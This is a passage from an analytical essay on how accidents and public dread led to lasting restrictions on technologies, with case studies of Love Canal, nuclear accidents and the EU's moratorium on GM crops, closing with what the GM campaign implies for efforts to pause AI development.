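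Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump where a chemical company had buried 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident, read alarming newspaper stories, went door to door and built a movement. The local health department responded with tables of figures and no explanation, which did not reassure residents. By August the state's health commissioner and then President Carter had declared emergencies. Later studies reported miscarriages and damaged chromosomes. Other scientists discredited both findings within a few years, but anyone who questioned them risked being accused of taking part in a cover-up. In May 1980 residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up abandoned waste sites.

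Love Canal resembles the drug case because work on a law had begun before the news coverage. The Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting such a law when the coverage started in 1978. But the alarm over Love Canal spread more widely, and 80% of Americans told pollsters they wanted prompt federal action on dumps.

Kuran and Sunstein also try to explain why the law lasted. Once a belief is widely accepted, they argue, people who come to doubt it gain little by speaking up and may lose friends, so most stay quiet and younger people learn the accepted view. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the clean-up, although follow-up studies had found no abnormal pattern of illness among Love Canal's residents.

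They also argue that the same facts and the same public can produce opposite outcomes depending on the first reports, which would make restrictions hard to predict. If early coverage had described minor contamination, anyone raising the alarm would have looked foolish and public concern might have faded. On that view, dread is as much a result of the cascade as a cause of it, and we could use ratings taken before an accident only to identify which hazards are prone to cascades.

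Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, dispute the account of public fear that Sunstein developed from this work. Sunstein treats much of that fear as error and wants to shift decisions to experts insulated from politics. Kahan and colleagues answer that people's cultural values shape which dangers they take seriously, so an expert who overrules people's fear may also be overruling their values. Kuran and Sunstein had already conceded part of this argument, allowing that people may reasonably find one risk less acceptable than another of equal size, and that cascades sometimes draw attention to serious problems that officials have neglected.

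### Where the seven conditions come from

Most of the seven conditions that might predict a lasting restriction come from one or more of these accounts.

| Condition | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High dread | Hazard-rating surveys; social amplification | Three Mile Island |
| Blame clearly traced to the technology | Birkland's focusing events | Exxon Valdez |
| Damaged trust in regulators | Social amplification; Kuran and Sunstein | Love Canal |
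| Little visible public benefit | Hazard-rating surveys | Abandoned waste dumps |
| A drafted rule ready | Kingdon's policy windows | The 1938 drug law, Superfund |
| Organised advocates, weak or divided industry | Birkland; Kuran and Sunstein; capture theory | Gibbs's homeowners' association |
| Decision rules that make a restriction hard to undo | Research on legislatures and vetoes | German and French nuclear laws |

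Only Kuran and Sunstein say much about why a law survives, and they attribute it to what people are willing to say in public. Legislative procedure can also keep a law in place. Repealing an American statute requires the approval of both houses of Congress and usually the president, so a law can remain in force after it loses majority support, even if everyone speaks freely.

### Three Mile Island and the order books

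Nuclear power offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. News of the serious accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 spread worldwide within days, so dozens of governments faced each accident at the same time.

It is hard to establish what the 1979 Three Mile Island accident changed in the United States, because many of the nuclear industry's problems began earlier. Koomey and Hultman (2011) reviewed the record of every American reactor in *Was the Three Mile Island Accident in 1979 the Main Cause...?*. Utilities eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered after 1973. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979. Construction was also getting slower and more expensive before the accident, and costs rose in France, Germany and Britain too, which had no accident of their own on that scale.

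Koomey and Hultman attribute much of the decline to slower growth in electricity demand. Until the early 1970s demand grew by about 7% a year, which doubles it in about ten years. After the oil shock of 1973 growth fell to around 3%. A utility that ordered plants in 1973 expecting demand to double by 1983 would have seen it rise by only about a third. Utilities like to keep spare capacity of 15 to 20% above peak demand, but it reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Interest rates then peaked at about 20%, just as utilities were borrowing to finish plants that took many years to build. Koomey and Hultman accept that the safety rules adopted after the accident raised costs and delayed reactors under construction, but conclude that the other causes together mattered more. Hultman and Koomey (2013) made the same case after Fukushima.

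Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The Effect of TMI on the Electric Grid*, interpret the cancellations differently. Before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had abandoned only three reactors on which construction had begun, but between 1980 and 1984 they abandoned 32. Abandoning a partly built reactor loses far more money than cancelling an order on paper, so a jump of that size suggests that something new had happened.

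One study estimated how the 1979 Three Mile Island accident affected US reactor building by using a *synthetic control*, a mix of other countries weighted to match US reactor building before the accident. It treats the gap that opened afterwards between the US and this mix as the effect of the accident. It concludes that without the accident the US could have had 200 more reactors today, and that each reactor would have been about three times as powerful.

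The second figure is hard to believe, and the method has a weakness that would inflate both. It attributes to the accident everything that happened after 1979 in the US but not in the comparison countries, including the effects of America's excess capacity and of a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to independent companies. The 32 abandoned reactors are good evidence that the accident and the rules that followed did real damage to projects under way. Neither analysis can show how many new orders the accident prevented, because utilities were hardly placing any by then.

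### The same news in different countries

Other governments mostly treated Three Mile Island as an American failure that they could learn from. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and France kept building reactors. Swedish parties were already fighting over nuclear power when the country held a referendum in 1980. Its parliament then resolved to close every reactor by 2010. It did not keep to that plan, and in 2010 it voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

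Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached much of Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and the country had shut its last reactors by 1990. France also received fallout but kept its nuclear programme, which dread alone does not explain. Slovic and several colleagues compared French and American surveys from the early 1990s and found that the French thought nuclear power about as risky as Americans did. But the French had more trust in the experts and officials who ran it, and were more inclined to think their country needed it.

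Kuran and Sunstein use the contrast between France and the US to argue that countries can settle on different beliefs about the same risk. In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) attributes such differences partly to which examples come easily to mind in each country. The survey comparison fits that explanation poorly, since perceived risk was similar while trust and benefit differed.

In Germany, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in late 2010. Three days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended the postponement, and about three months later it committed to closing every reactor by 2022. Poberejsky and Gex point out that scientists had not yet had time to establish what had gone wrong. Japan's parliamentary inquiry later called the accident a "profoundly manmade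 disaster" and blamed people who could have foreseen it. A plant nearer the epicentre had shut down safely behind a higher sea wall. The last German reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The British government asked its chief nuclear inspector for a review, which found no reason to curtail nuclear power, and approved a new plant at Hinkley Point in 2016. France ordered expensive safety improvements. A 2015 French law also capped nuclear capacity and set a target of cutting nuclear power's share of electricity from about 75% to 50%. Parliament postponed the target in 2019 and dropped both the target and the cap in 2023.

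Dependence on nuclear power might explain why France kept it after Fukushima, but it cannot explain why Britain did. Britain got about 16% of its electricity from reactors in 2010, against about 22% in Germany. Germany differed from Britain mainly in its politics. It had a phase-out law less than ten years old, which the government could in effect restore, and a Green party that proportional representation had kept in parliament for most of three decades. Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed since the 1950s, also held an election two weeks after the accident, and the Greens won. Britain had an anti-nuclear tradition too, and an anti-nuclear party, the Liberal Democrats, was in government, but it had already agreed not to block new plants.

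Germans may also have feared nuclear power more than the British did. Without comparable ratings of that fear from before 2011, its effect can't be separated from that of the other factors, and a more fearful country would probably elect more Greens in the first place. Still, the severity of the Fukushima accident did not decide whether a country kept nuclear power. Japan suffered the evacuation and contamination but went back to nuclear power, while Germany, 9,000 kilometres away, gave it up.

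### Chernobyl, the ozone hole and treaties

International agreements are harder to reach than national laws because a majority cannot outvote the governments that object. Yet by September 1986, only five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted two binding conventions. One requires states to warn others of a nuclear accident, and the other arranges help. The Soviet Union had said nothing about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion. Governments negotiated both conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body to which the Soviet Union already belonged and whose experts both Cold War blocs trusted.

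The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also owed a lot to work done before the shock of the ozone hole. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. American campaigners publicised the warning, and the US banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The chemical company DuPont had fought regulation for years, but it expected to profit from selling substitutes and came to support a treaty.

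Three Mile Island, whose harm stayed inside one country, led to no treaty at all. Covid-19 led to a pandemic agreement, but only after more than three years of negotiation, without the United States and with no means of enforcement. Across these cases, governments reached strong agreements quickly when five conditions held:

- an international body with expertise and standing already existed;
- the cause was beyond dispute;
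- the harm crossed borders;
- the main governments' interests pointed the same way;
- somebody had already worked out a remedy.

Two of these, a clear cause and a prepared remedy, are also among the seven conditions for national restrictions. Fear is not among the five, but every one of these events frightened people, so they can't show what would happen without it. Four or five cases are also far too few to test five conditions, and people cite these cases because they led to something memorable or conspicuously failed to. After Fukushima, governments adopted only a non-binding plan, although experts gave the accident the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl and a trusted agency was ready to act. Less of the fallout crossed borders, and the conventions of 1986 already covered warning and assistance.

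### What famous accidents leave out

A collection of famous accidents can greatly exaggerate how often accidents lead to lasting restrictions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 serious accidents occur over several decades and 30 of them lead to lasting restrictions. Historians write about 25 of those 30 and 25 of the 970 that changed nothing. A reader of the histories would conclude that half of serious accidents lead to lasting restrictions, when only 3% do.

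The same selection can make a condition look decisive when it hardly matters. Suppose people dreaded the technology in 24 of the 30 cases that led to restrictions and in 700 of the 970 that did not. The chance of a restriction is then 24 in 724, or 3.3%, with high dread, and 6 in 276, or 2.2%, without it. Dread raises the chance only a little in this example, but nobody could learn this by studying only the accidents that produced laws.

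Kuran and Sunstein chose three scares that they regarded as costly mistakes: Love Canal, the pesticide Alar, and the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. In a footnote, they admit that their use of vivid cases exploits readers' own reliance on the availability heuristic. The cases illustrate how a cascade works but cannot show how often alarm leads to a bad law, or to any law.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, reduces the problem by comparing responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures that hid inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. That variety is valuable evidence against the simple form of the tragedy narrative, but the book covers only crises big enough to be remembered.

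Estimates of what protest contributed are also uncertain because they depend on guessing what would have happened without it. The rough figures in circulation credit protest with 10 to 30 percentage points of the probability that Germany would phase out nuclear power, and with 5 to 25 points for the first national bans on CFCs. They are based on a few hours' reading per case, and the cases come from the kind of list campaigners would naturally draw up, of technologies that governments did restrict. Hindsight can also distort the estimates by making a law that passed seem certain once the protests began. If the law would have had a 60% chance without protest and a 70% chance with it, protest added only 10 points. In the case of CFCs, DuPont's change of position overlapped with the boycotts of aerosols, so their effects are hard to separate.

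Countries can regulate the same risk differently even when no accident explains the difference. The EU applies the same very low limit, 0.1 micrograms per litre, to nearly every approved pesticide in drinking water, while the US sets a limit for each pesticide after weighing toxicology, costs and benefits. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) reviews eight frameworks that might account for such differences. Experts in two countries may interpret the same uncertain studies differently, or agree on the studies and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Coalitions of advocates may be stronger in one country, or national cultures may differ in how much uncertainty people tolerate. The review also covers social amplification and the psychometric paradigm. Clahsen and colleagues chose the eight frameworks from their own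 experience and did not test them against one another, so the review does not establish which ones explain the differences.

The best way to avoid the bias of studying famous cases is to pick cases at random, as James Hammitt and colleagues did in 2005 for health, safety and environmental rules in Europe and the United States. They took a random sample of 100 from a list of nearly 3,000 risks and judged which side regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference. Europe had become somewhat stricter relative to the US since about 1990, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change. They compared levels of regulation and did not trace what had caused each rule, so their results don't show how often an accident led to one. The results do suggest that GM crops, on which Europe and the US diverged within a few years,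 are far from typical.

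## How Europe came to restrict genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes breeders have altered in a laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another species. Most varieties that went on sale in the 1990s either survived a weedkiller that the seed company also sold or made a protein that kills caterpillars. The second kind are called Bt crops, after the bacterium that supplied the gene. American farmers began planting both kinds on a large scale in 1996, and by 2018 they grew more than 70 million hectares. Farmers in the European Union (EU) grew about 0.1 million hectares in 2018, all of it one type of maize and most of it in Spain.

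Europe restricted GM crops without ever having a GM accident comparable to Three Mile Island. The event that did most to discredit its food regulators was the spread of mad cow disease through cattle feed, which did not involve GM crops.

### A law before the alarm

The EU had a special law on GM organisms six years before GM food reached most European shops. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* (Skogstad, 2011) traces the law partly to trade. In the early 1980s the European Commission, the EU's executive, saw no need for special rules, but then Denmark and Germany began writing their own. European governments had committed to a single market in 1987, and seeds that were legal in one country and banned in the next would have undermined it.

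The Commission's environment department took over the issue and argued that common rules would also reduce public mistrust and so help the industry. Green parties and environmental groups found allies in the European Parliament, where a proposal for a five-year ban on some products failed by a single vote. The biotechnology industry opposed a special law but was too weak and badly organised to prevent one.

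European Community governments adopted Directive 90/220 in April 1990. It required a risk assessment of every GM organism before anyone released or sold it, on the grounds that the effects might be irreversible. The United States had decided in 1986 to regulate GM organisms under its existing laws.

The approval procedure matters for what happened later. Once the EU had 15 members, in 1995, it worked like this:

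1. A company applied in one country, whose authorities assessed the product.
2. If they were satisfied, the other 14 governments had 60 days to object.
3. If any of them objected, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national officials. The draft needed a qualified majority, which meant 62 of 87 votes, with larger countries holding more votes.
4. If the committee did not reach 62, the draft went to the Council, where national ministers voted under the same threshold.
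5. If the ministers had not acted within three months, the Commission adopted its own draft.
6. The country that had received the application then issued the final written consent.

Under the formal rules, a deadlock among governments led to approval. The directive also had a safeguard clause that let a government provisionally ban an approved product if it had good reason to think the product was dangerous.

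### Cattle, soya and maize

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had been spreading through British herds since the 1980s. Ministers repeatedly assured the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a burger on camera. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had contracted a new, fatal brain disease, most likely from BSE.

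National and EU regulators had relied on scientists who advised them that people could not catch BSE from beef. According to Skogstad, consumer and environmental groups used the episode as proof that official experts would overlook a danger to shoppers. The EU handled BSE through committees of national representatives, the same kind of body that voted on GM products. *The Perils of Committee Governance* (Krapohl and Zurek, 2006) examines how governments bargained over BSE in those committees.

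In April 1996, within weeks of the announcement, the Commission approved a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive the company's weedkiller. The first shipments arrived that autumn, and Greenpeace activists met the ships at port. American exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and no law required a label. Soya goes into bread, margarine, chocolate and ready meals, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained the new beans or avoid them.

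Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling GM tomato purée in Britain in 1996. It was clearly labelled and came in a bigger tin than ordinary purée for the same price, and it sold well for about three years. The public was evidently not yet horrified by GM food, at least when people could choose and could see what they gained.

The open quarrel began over Bt maize. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy applied for approval in France, and other governments objected, partly because the plant carried a gene for resistance to a common antibiotic. When ministers voted in June 1996, only France supported approval. The Commission's scientific committees then advised that the maize posed no risk, and the Commission approved it in January 1997, as the directive required. The European Parliament condemned the decision by 407 votes to 2.

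Austria and Luxembourg invoked the safeguard clause within weeks and banned the maize. Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the EU's top scientific committee had found no new evidence to support Austria's ban, but that the Commission was unlikely to go to court over it. A government that failed to block a crop in Brussels could therefore ban it at home with little risk of legal action.

### A potato, a butterfly and the supermarkets

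In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, told a British television programme that rats had grown poorly and had weaker immune responses after eating potatoes modified to make an insecticidal protein. He said he would not eat GM food if given the choice. The institute suspended him within days and later accused him of muddling his data. In February 1999 about twenty scientists publicly took his side, and British newspapers ran the story for weeks. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work that year and judged it too flawed to support any conclusion.

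The scientist's suspension probably did more political damage than his rat study. Two years after the BSE announcement, people were quick to suspect a cover-up when an institute silenced someone who had raised an alarm about food.

The second scientific scare came from the United States. On 20 May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that 44% of monarch butterfly caterpillars fed leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen died within four days, while none fed clean leaves died. The laboratory test did not measure how much pollen caterpillars meet in the wild. The monarch is an American butterfly, but *The Independent* reported that the Commission put new GM applications on hold because of the finding. American regulators asked for more research and left Bt maize on the market.

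Supermarkets moved faster than governments. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Most large British chains and several big manufacturers followed in the spring of 1999, under pressure from campaigners who handed out leaflets and had easy access to journalists. A few chains sell most of the food in northern Europe, so campaigners needed to persuade only a handful of companies. Dropping GM ingredients cost the chains little, because they could buy non-GM soya from Brazil or use another oil.

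### Thirty votes

Environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 to agree a stricter version of the directive. Greece and France wanted a formal moratorium on approvals in the meantime. The Council's lawyers advised that ministers could not suspend a law in force, according to a British minister's answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1999). The ministers rejected the formal moratorium.

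Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg then issued a declaration pressing the Commission to submit full draft rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. They said they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted such rules. The declaration appears in *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, a document from the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget).

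Together, these five governments could keep a product from getting the 62 votes it needed. France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, for a total of 30. The other ten governments had 57.

Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed a separate declaration, promising to authorise nothing until somebody showed that a product had "no adverse effect" on the environment or health. No study can prove the complete absence of harm, so a strict reading of that test would have stopped every authorisation. The seven held 39 votes, which gave them 69 of the 87 together with the five. The rules let a minority block approvals, but a large majority wanted a halt or something close to it. The environment ministers of France, Germany and Italy all belonged to Green parties. Germany's, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that the result would be a de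 facto moratorium, though "legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

Blocking a qualified majority should not have been enough to stop an approval, because the directive required the Commission to adopt its own draft when ministers could not agree, as it had done with the maize in 1997. The Commission still said in public that it had "a clear legal obligation" to follow the procedure, according to BioWorld. But the Parliament had censured it for the maize approval, and in March 1999 all the commissioners had resigned over a report on mismanagement and were serving as caretakers. They did not force through another unpopular product. Some governments also blocked products at the last step of the procedure, when a national government had to give written consent. France never issued it for two types of GM oilseed rape that the Commission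 had approved in 1997, so nobody could legally sell them.

The declarations announced a halt that had already begun. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates the last approval of a GM crop to April 1998, while Skogstad dates the last approval of any GM product to October 1998. Both are right, because the products approved in October were carnations for florists. Before the Luxembourg meeting, a Commission spokesman told The Independent that the planned declaration would only "underline what is current practice".

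### From the moratorium to the opt-out

The five governments got the new rules they had asked for. A 2001 directive replaced the 1990 one and required companies to monitor GM crops after approval. It also limited each approval to ten years, as a British minister had explained in Hansard during the negotiations. Two regulations in 2003 required companies to trace GM ingredients from farm to shop and to label any food in which GM material made up more than 0.9% of an ingredient. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed needed no label.

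A bargain over labelling ended the moratorium. Skogstad, who interviewed people on both sides, found that Greenpeace had given up on an outright ban and expected mandatory labels to have much the same effect, because shoppers would avoid labelled products. The industry accepted labels in return for new approvals. In May 2004 the Commission approved a tinned Bt sweetcorn after ministers had failed to agree.

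Since then, deadlocks have again ended in approval. Governments have rarely reached a qualified majority for or against a GM product, and the Commission has approved dozens for import as food and animal feed. The voting rule was much the same in 1997, 1999 and 2004, and only the Commission's willingness to act on a deadlock changed.

After the moratorium the Commission approved only one new GM crop for planting, a starch potato from the German company BASF in 2010, and an EU court annulled that approval three years later. National bans on older GM crops also stayed in place. In June 2005 the Commission proposed that five governments lift their bans, but ministers rejected the proposals by a qualified majority.

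The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles disputes between trading nations. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which the EU had denied (WTO, 2006). The panel held that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that the national bans lacked the risk assessments that trade rules require. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the panel attributed the halt to acts and omissions of the five governments, the Commission or both.

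The ruling changed little on European farms. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* points out that the complainants had not challenged the EU's approval law. Approvals had already restarted. Greenpeace predicted that American companies would "not sell a bushel more" because of the ruling. Canada and Argentina later settled, and the United States did not impose sanctions.

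The problem of 1996 returned in February 2014, when 19 of the 28 governments opposed the planting of a new Bt maize. Under the weighted voting system they fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it, and the law again required the Commission to approve it. The Commission held back, and in 2015 the EU changed the law so that each country could decide for itself. A government may now ask, without giving a reason, for its territory to be left out of an approval. If the company does not object within 30 days, the territory is left out. If it does object, the government can still ban the crop but must justify the ban, on grounds that may include town planning or farm policy as well as risk.

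Seventeen countries and some regions of two others used the opt-out that year, and Monsanto did not object. An Italian farmer who had planted Monsanto's maize anyway challenged the arrangement in court and lost in February 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Agriculture* (2026), explains that a ban on growing a crop does not restrict trade, since companies may still import products made from it and shoppers may still buy them.

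### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Gene editing can change a plant's existing genes at a chosen spot without adding any from another species. Breeders hoped the old GM rules would not apply, but in July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that they did. Governments then asked the Commission for a study, and the Commission proposed a separate law in July 2023.

The Council adopted that law on 21 April 2026 and the Parliament on 17 June. According to European Commission (2026), Regulation 2026/1388 entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. As of early December 2026, gene-edited plants remain under the existing GM rules, and the Commission must write the detailed procedures before the new regulation applies.

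The law divides the plants into two categories (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Category 1 covers plants that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once national authorities have verified this, the GM rules no longer apply. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the two traits that made GM crops notorious in the 1990s, cannot enter category 1. The Parliament had asked for this exclusion, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

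Two lawsuits against the new law are pending. Slovakia has sued in the Court of Justice, and a group led by a German organic plant-breeding association has sued in the EU's lower court, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September. Slovakia relies on the 2018 ruling and argues that gene-edited plants are GM organisms whatever the new law calls them. The consumer group SAFE (2026) supports the suit because category 1 products will no longer be subject to the labelling and tracing rules. The lawsuits do not by themselves suspend the law.

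The 2026 law leaves the original restriction in place. A maize plant with a bacterial gene faces the same rules as before, and governments can still ban its cultivation, as they can for category 2 plants. It took eight years after the court ruling to pass a law relaxing its effects, and that law still had to exclude the crops people first objected to.

### What moved before the rules and what moved after

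Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, included questions about biotechnology every few years. Optimism that biotechnology would improve life had been falling since 1991, before the BSE announcement and before anyone in Europe could buy GM food. Opposition to GM food then rose between the 1996 and 1999 surveys, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

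Eurobarometer surveyed opinion in 1996 and then not until 1999, so its results cannot show whether opinion turned before or after approvals stopped in 1998. The order of events is more informative. Public fear cannot have produced the directive, which came when few people had heard of the technology. The soya shipments, the maize approval and the first national bans all came between late 1996 and early 1997, before approvals stopped. Pusztai went on television four months after the last crop approval, and the British press storm, most of the supermarket withdrawals and the butterfly paper came in 1999. These scares did not start the moratorium, though they may have hardened it and helped to produce the strict laws that followed.

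In 1999 George Gaskell and colleagues published a comparison in *Science* of European survey answers from late 1996 and American answers from about a year later. Europeans were more opposed to GM food, and their newspapers had covered it more heavily. More Europeans held what the researchers called menacing images, such as the belief that eating a GM fruit could alter a person's own genes. Americans trusted their food regulators much more than Europeans trusted theirs. The two publics already differed by then, but the European survey took place after the BSE announcement, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference BSE had caused.

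Later surveys suggest that the restrictions no longer depended on public fear. General optimism about biotechnology had recovered to its 1991 level by 2005, though most Europeans still disliked GM food. In 2019 Eurobarometer asked people to pick their main worries about food from a list, and 27% chose GM ingredients, well behind residues of antibiotics and pesticides. The question differed from the older ones, so the figures do not form a trend. Still, a worry that about a quarter of people chose is not an obvious reason for keeping most of a continent's fields closed to GM crops.

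### Why the United States went the other way

Americans ate the same genetically modified soya and maize from 1996, mostly without knowing it. Any explanation of the European restrictions has to include what was different in Europe.

Dread alone explains Europe's restrictions poorly. In the hazard ratings that Slovic published in 1987, Americans placed DNA technology near the top of the unknown axis, yet the United States allowed GM crops. Gaskell's group also found that Europeans judged GM food on more than risk. People would accept some risk from a product they thought useful, but those with moral objections tended to reject it whatever the risk. That helps explain why "Frankenfood" was such an effective slogan, since it conveys disgust at tampering with nature more than fear of a catastrophe.

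Damaged trust better explains why Europe and the United States diverged, because the United States had not yet found a case of BSE and its regulators kept their reputation. But it does not fit the pattern within Europe. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet its government opposed the moratorium. Greece and Austria, among the fiercest opponents of GM crops, had found no BSE in their own cattle by 1999. Denmark and Germany already wanted special rules for genetic engineering in the 1980s. BSE does not explain why some governments disliked GM crops, but it probably destroyed the authority of the EU's expert committees in every member state at once, which allowed those governments to defy the committees.

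Bernauer and Meins, in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003), put more weight on organisation. Public outrage made it easier for European campaigners to recruit and coordinate. Because decisions were made at several levels of government, they had many places to apply pressure. Their campaigns then led supermarkets and food manufacturers that had nothing to gain from GM ingredients to abandon the seed companies. In the United States, seed companies, farmers and food processors stayed united, and federal agencies made the decisions, with little room for opponents to influence them. This explanation fits the timing of 1999 well, but it does not explain the outrage, and the supermarkets acted after the approvals had stopped.

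Others suspect that trade interests played a part. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, point out that the seed technology was mainly American, while many of the companies that sold the pesticides it replaced were European. Sales of farm chemicals fell by about 10% around 2000 as farmers spent the money on GM seed instead. They argue that European governments had less reason to support a technology that cut their exports. The United States was also fighting the EU at the WTO over hormone-treated beef, and Skogstad describes how campaigners presented GM food as another American product that Washington wanted to force on Europe.

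Commercial interests seem to explain why Europe's restrictions fall on cultivation and labelled food better than they explain why the restrictions exist. The maize that started the dispute came from a Swiss company, and the European industry association lobbied for looser rules, so the restrictions are unlikely to have begun as a plan to protect European business. Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported soya, and the EU has continued to allow it as feed without requiring labels on the meat.

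Institutional explanations concern how rules are made. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel shows that American rules on health and the environment were often stricter than Europe's until about 1990, which counts against the idea that Europe has always been more cautious. Pollack and Shaffer (2009) describe the regulation of GM food in both places as entrenched, with each side's early choices limiting its later ones. An American company needed the agreement of a few agencies, while a company in Europe needed the Commission to be willing to overrule national governments, which were free to ignore its decision. Institutional explanations account better than the others for why the restrictions outlasted the panic.

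No single factor explains Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. People on both continents were uneasy about the crops. BSE and the campaigners best explain when the restrictions began, and the voting rules best explain why they lasted.

The United States had an accident that was blamed directly on a GM crop, as Europe never had, but it did not restrict GM crops in general. In September 2000, campaigners found StarLink, a Bt maize, in taco shells. Regulators had approved it only for animals because it might cause allergies. Companies recalled about 300 products, and regulators stopped approving GM crops only for animal feed.

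### The seven conditions

| Condition | Europe, 1996 to 1999 | United States, same years |
|---|---|---|
| High dread | Partly: strangeness and moral objection more than fear of catastrophe | Weaker |
| Blame clearly traced to the technology | No | No, until StarLink |
| Damaged trust in regulators | Yes | No |
| Little visible public benefit | Yes, apart from tomato purée | Yes |
| A drafted rule ready | Yes: the directive, its safeguard clause and a planned revision | No |
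| Organised advocates, weak or divided industry | Yes | No |
| Decision rules that make a restriction hard to undo | Yes | No restriction to undo |

Europe meets five of the seven conditions and half meets a sixth. It clearly fails the remaining one, blame traced to the technology, which would be the most important condition if accidents drove regulation. The crops had little visible benefit in both places, so this cannot explain why the two diverged, though it may have been necessary in Europe. The two places differed in how damaged trust was, whether a rule was ready to use, and the balance between campaigners and industry, but with only two cases nobody can say which difference mattered most. Hindsight also makes it easier to judge that a condition was met.

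### What carries over to AI

The GM campaign appeals to people who want to slow down AI because it stopped a profitable technology with powerful owners, without a disaster to prompt it. A 2023 study examined what the campaign implied for protesters seeking a US pause in AI development. It drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, and the researcher disclosed having joined several AI protests.

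The study found that small, theatrical protests had been enough in Europe, and it found no sign of marches in the tens of thousands. The events that shifted opinion, including BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, had no logical connection with GM food. Campaigners against GM food also had allies in government. AI protesters had none, which the study considered the main reason an AI pause was unlikely in the short run. It advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities of extinction and more about injustice. It also argued that opponents of GM food had a villain in Monsanto, while AI protesters tended to blame an "arms race", which gave them no specific target to protest against.

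That advice is based on one successful campaign, so it has the same weakness as a collection of famous accidents. The comparison with AI also fails in several ways.

More than a billion people already use AI, and a ban would take away something that voters use at work and at home. Almost nobody in Europe missed GM soya, which a supermarket could replace overnight without changing the taste of its biscuits. Campaigners could fairly answer that a limit on training future systems would leave today's products alone, but they would then give up the consumer boycott, the most effective tactic against GM food.

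Governments also regard AI as a military asset. They subsidised biotechnology in the hope of jobs and exports, but did not see GM crops as a matter of military competition. A government that suspended AI approvals, as Denmark and Greece suspended GM approvals, would have to justify the decision to its own armed forces.

AI is harder to stop at a border than GM soya, which arrived by ship in cargoes that activists could block and inspectors could test. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location reportedly rose by 400%. The chips and data centres behind AI are physical and easier to control, but only a few countries have most of them, and a national ban like Austria's would not affect those in other countries.

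Europe's restrictions on GM crops worked because their supporters had a local goal, such as keeping GM maize out of Austria. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and European fields stayed almost free of GM crops while American farmers planted tens of millions of hectares. A similar regional restriction on AI would be of little use to someone who fears a system that could do harm in any country, wherever it was built.

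## Whether restrictions born of dread addressed real hazards

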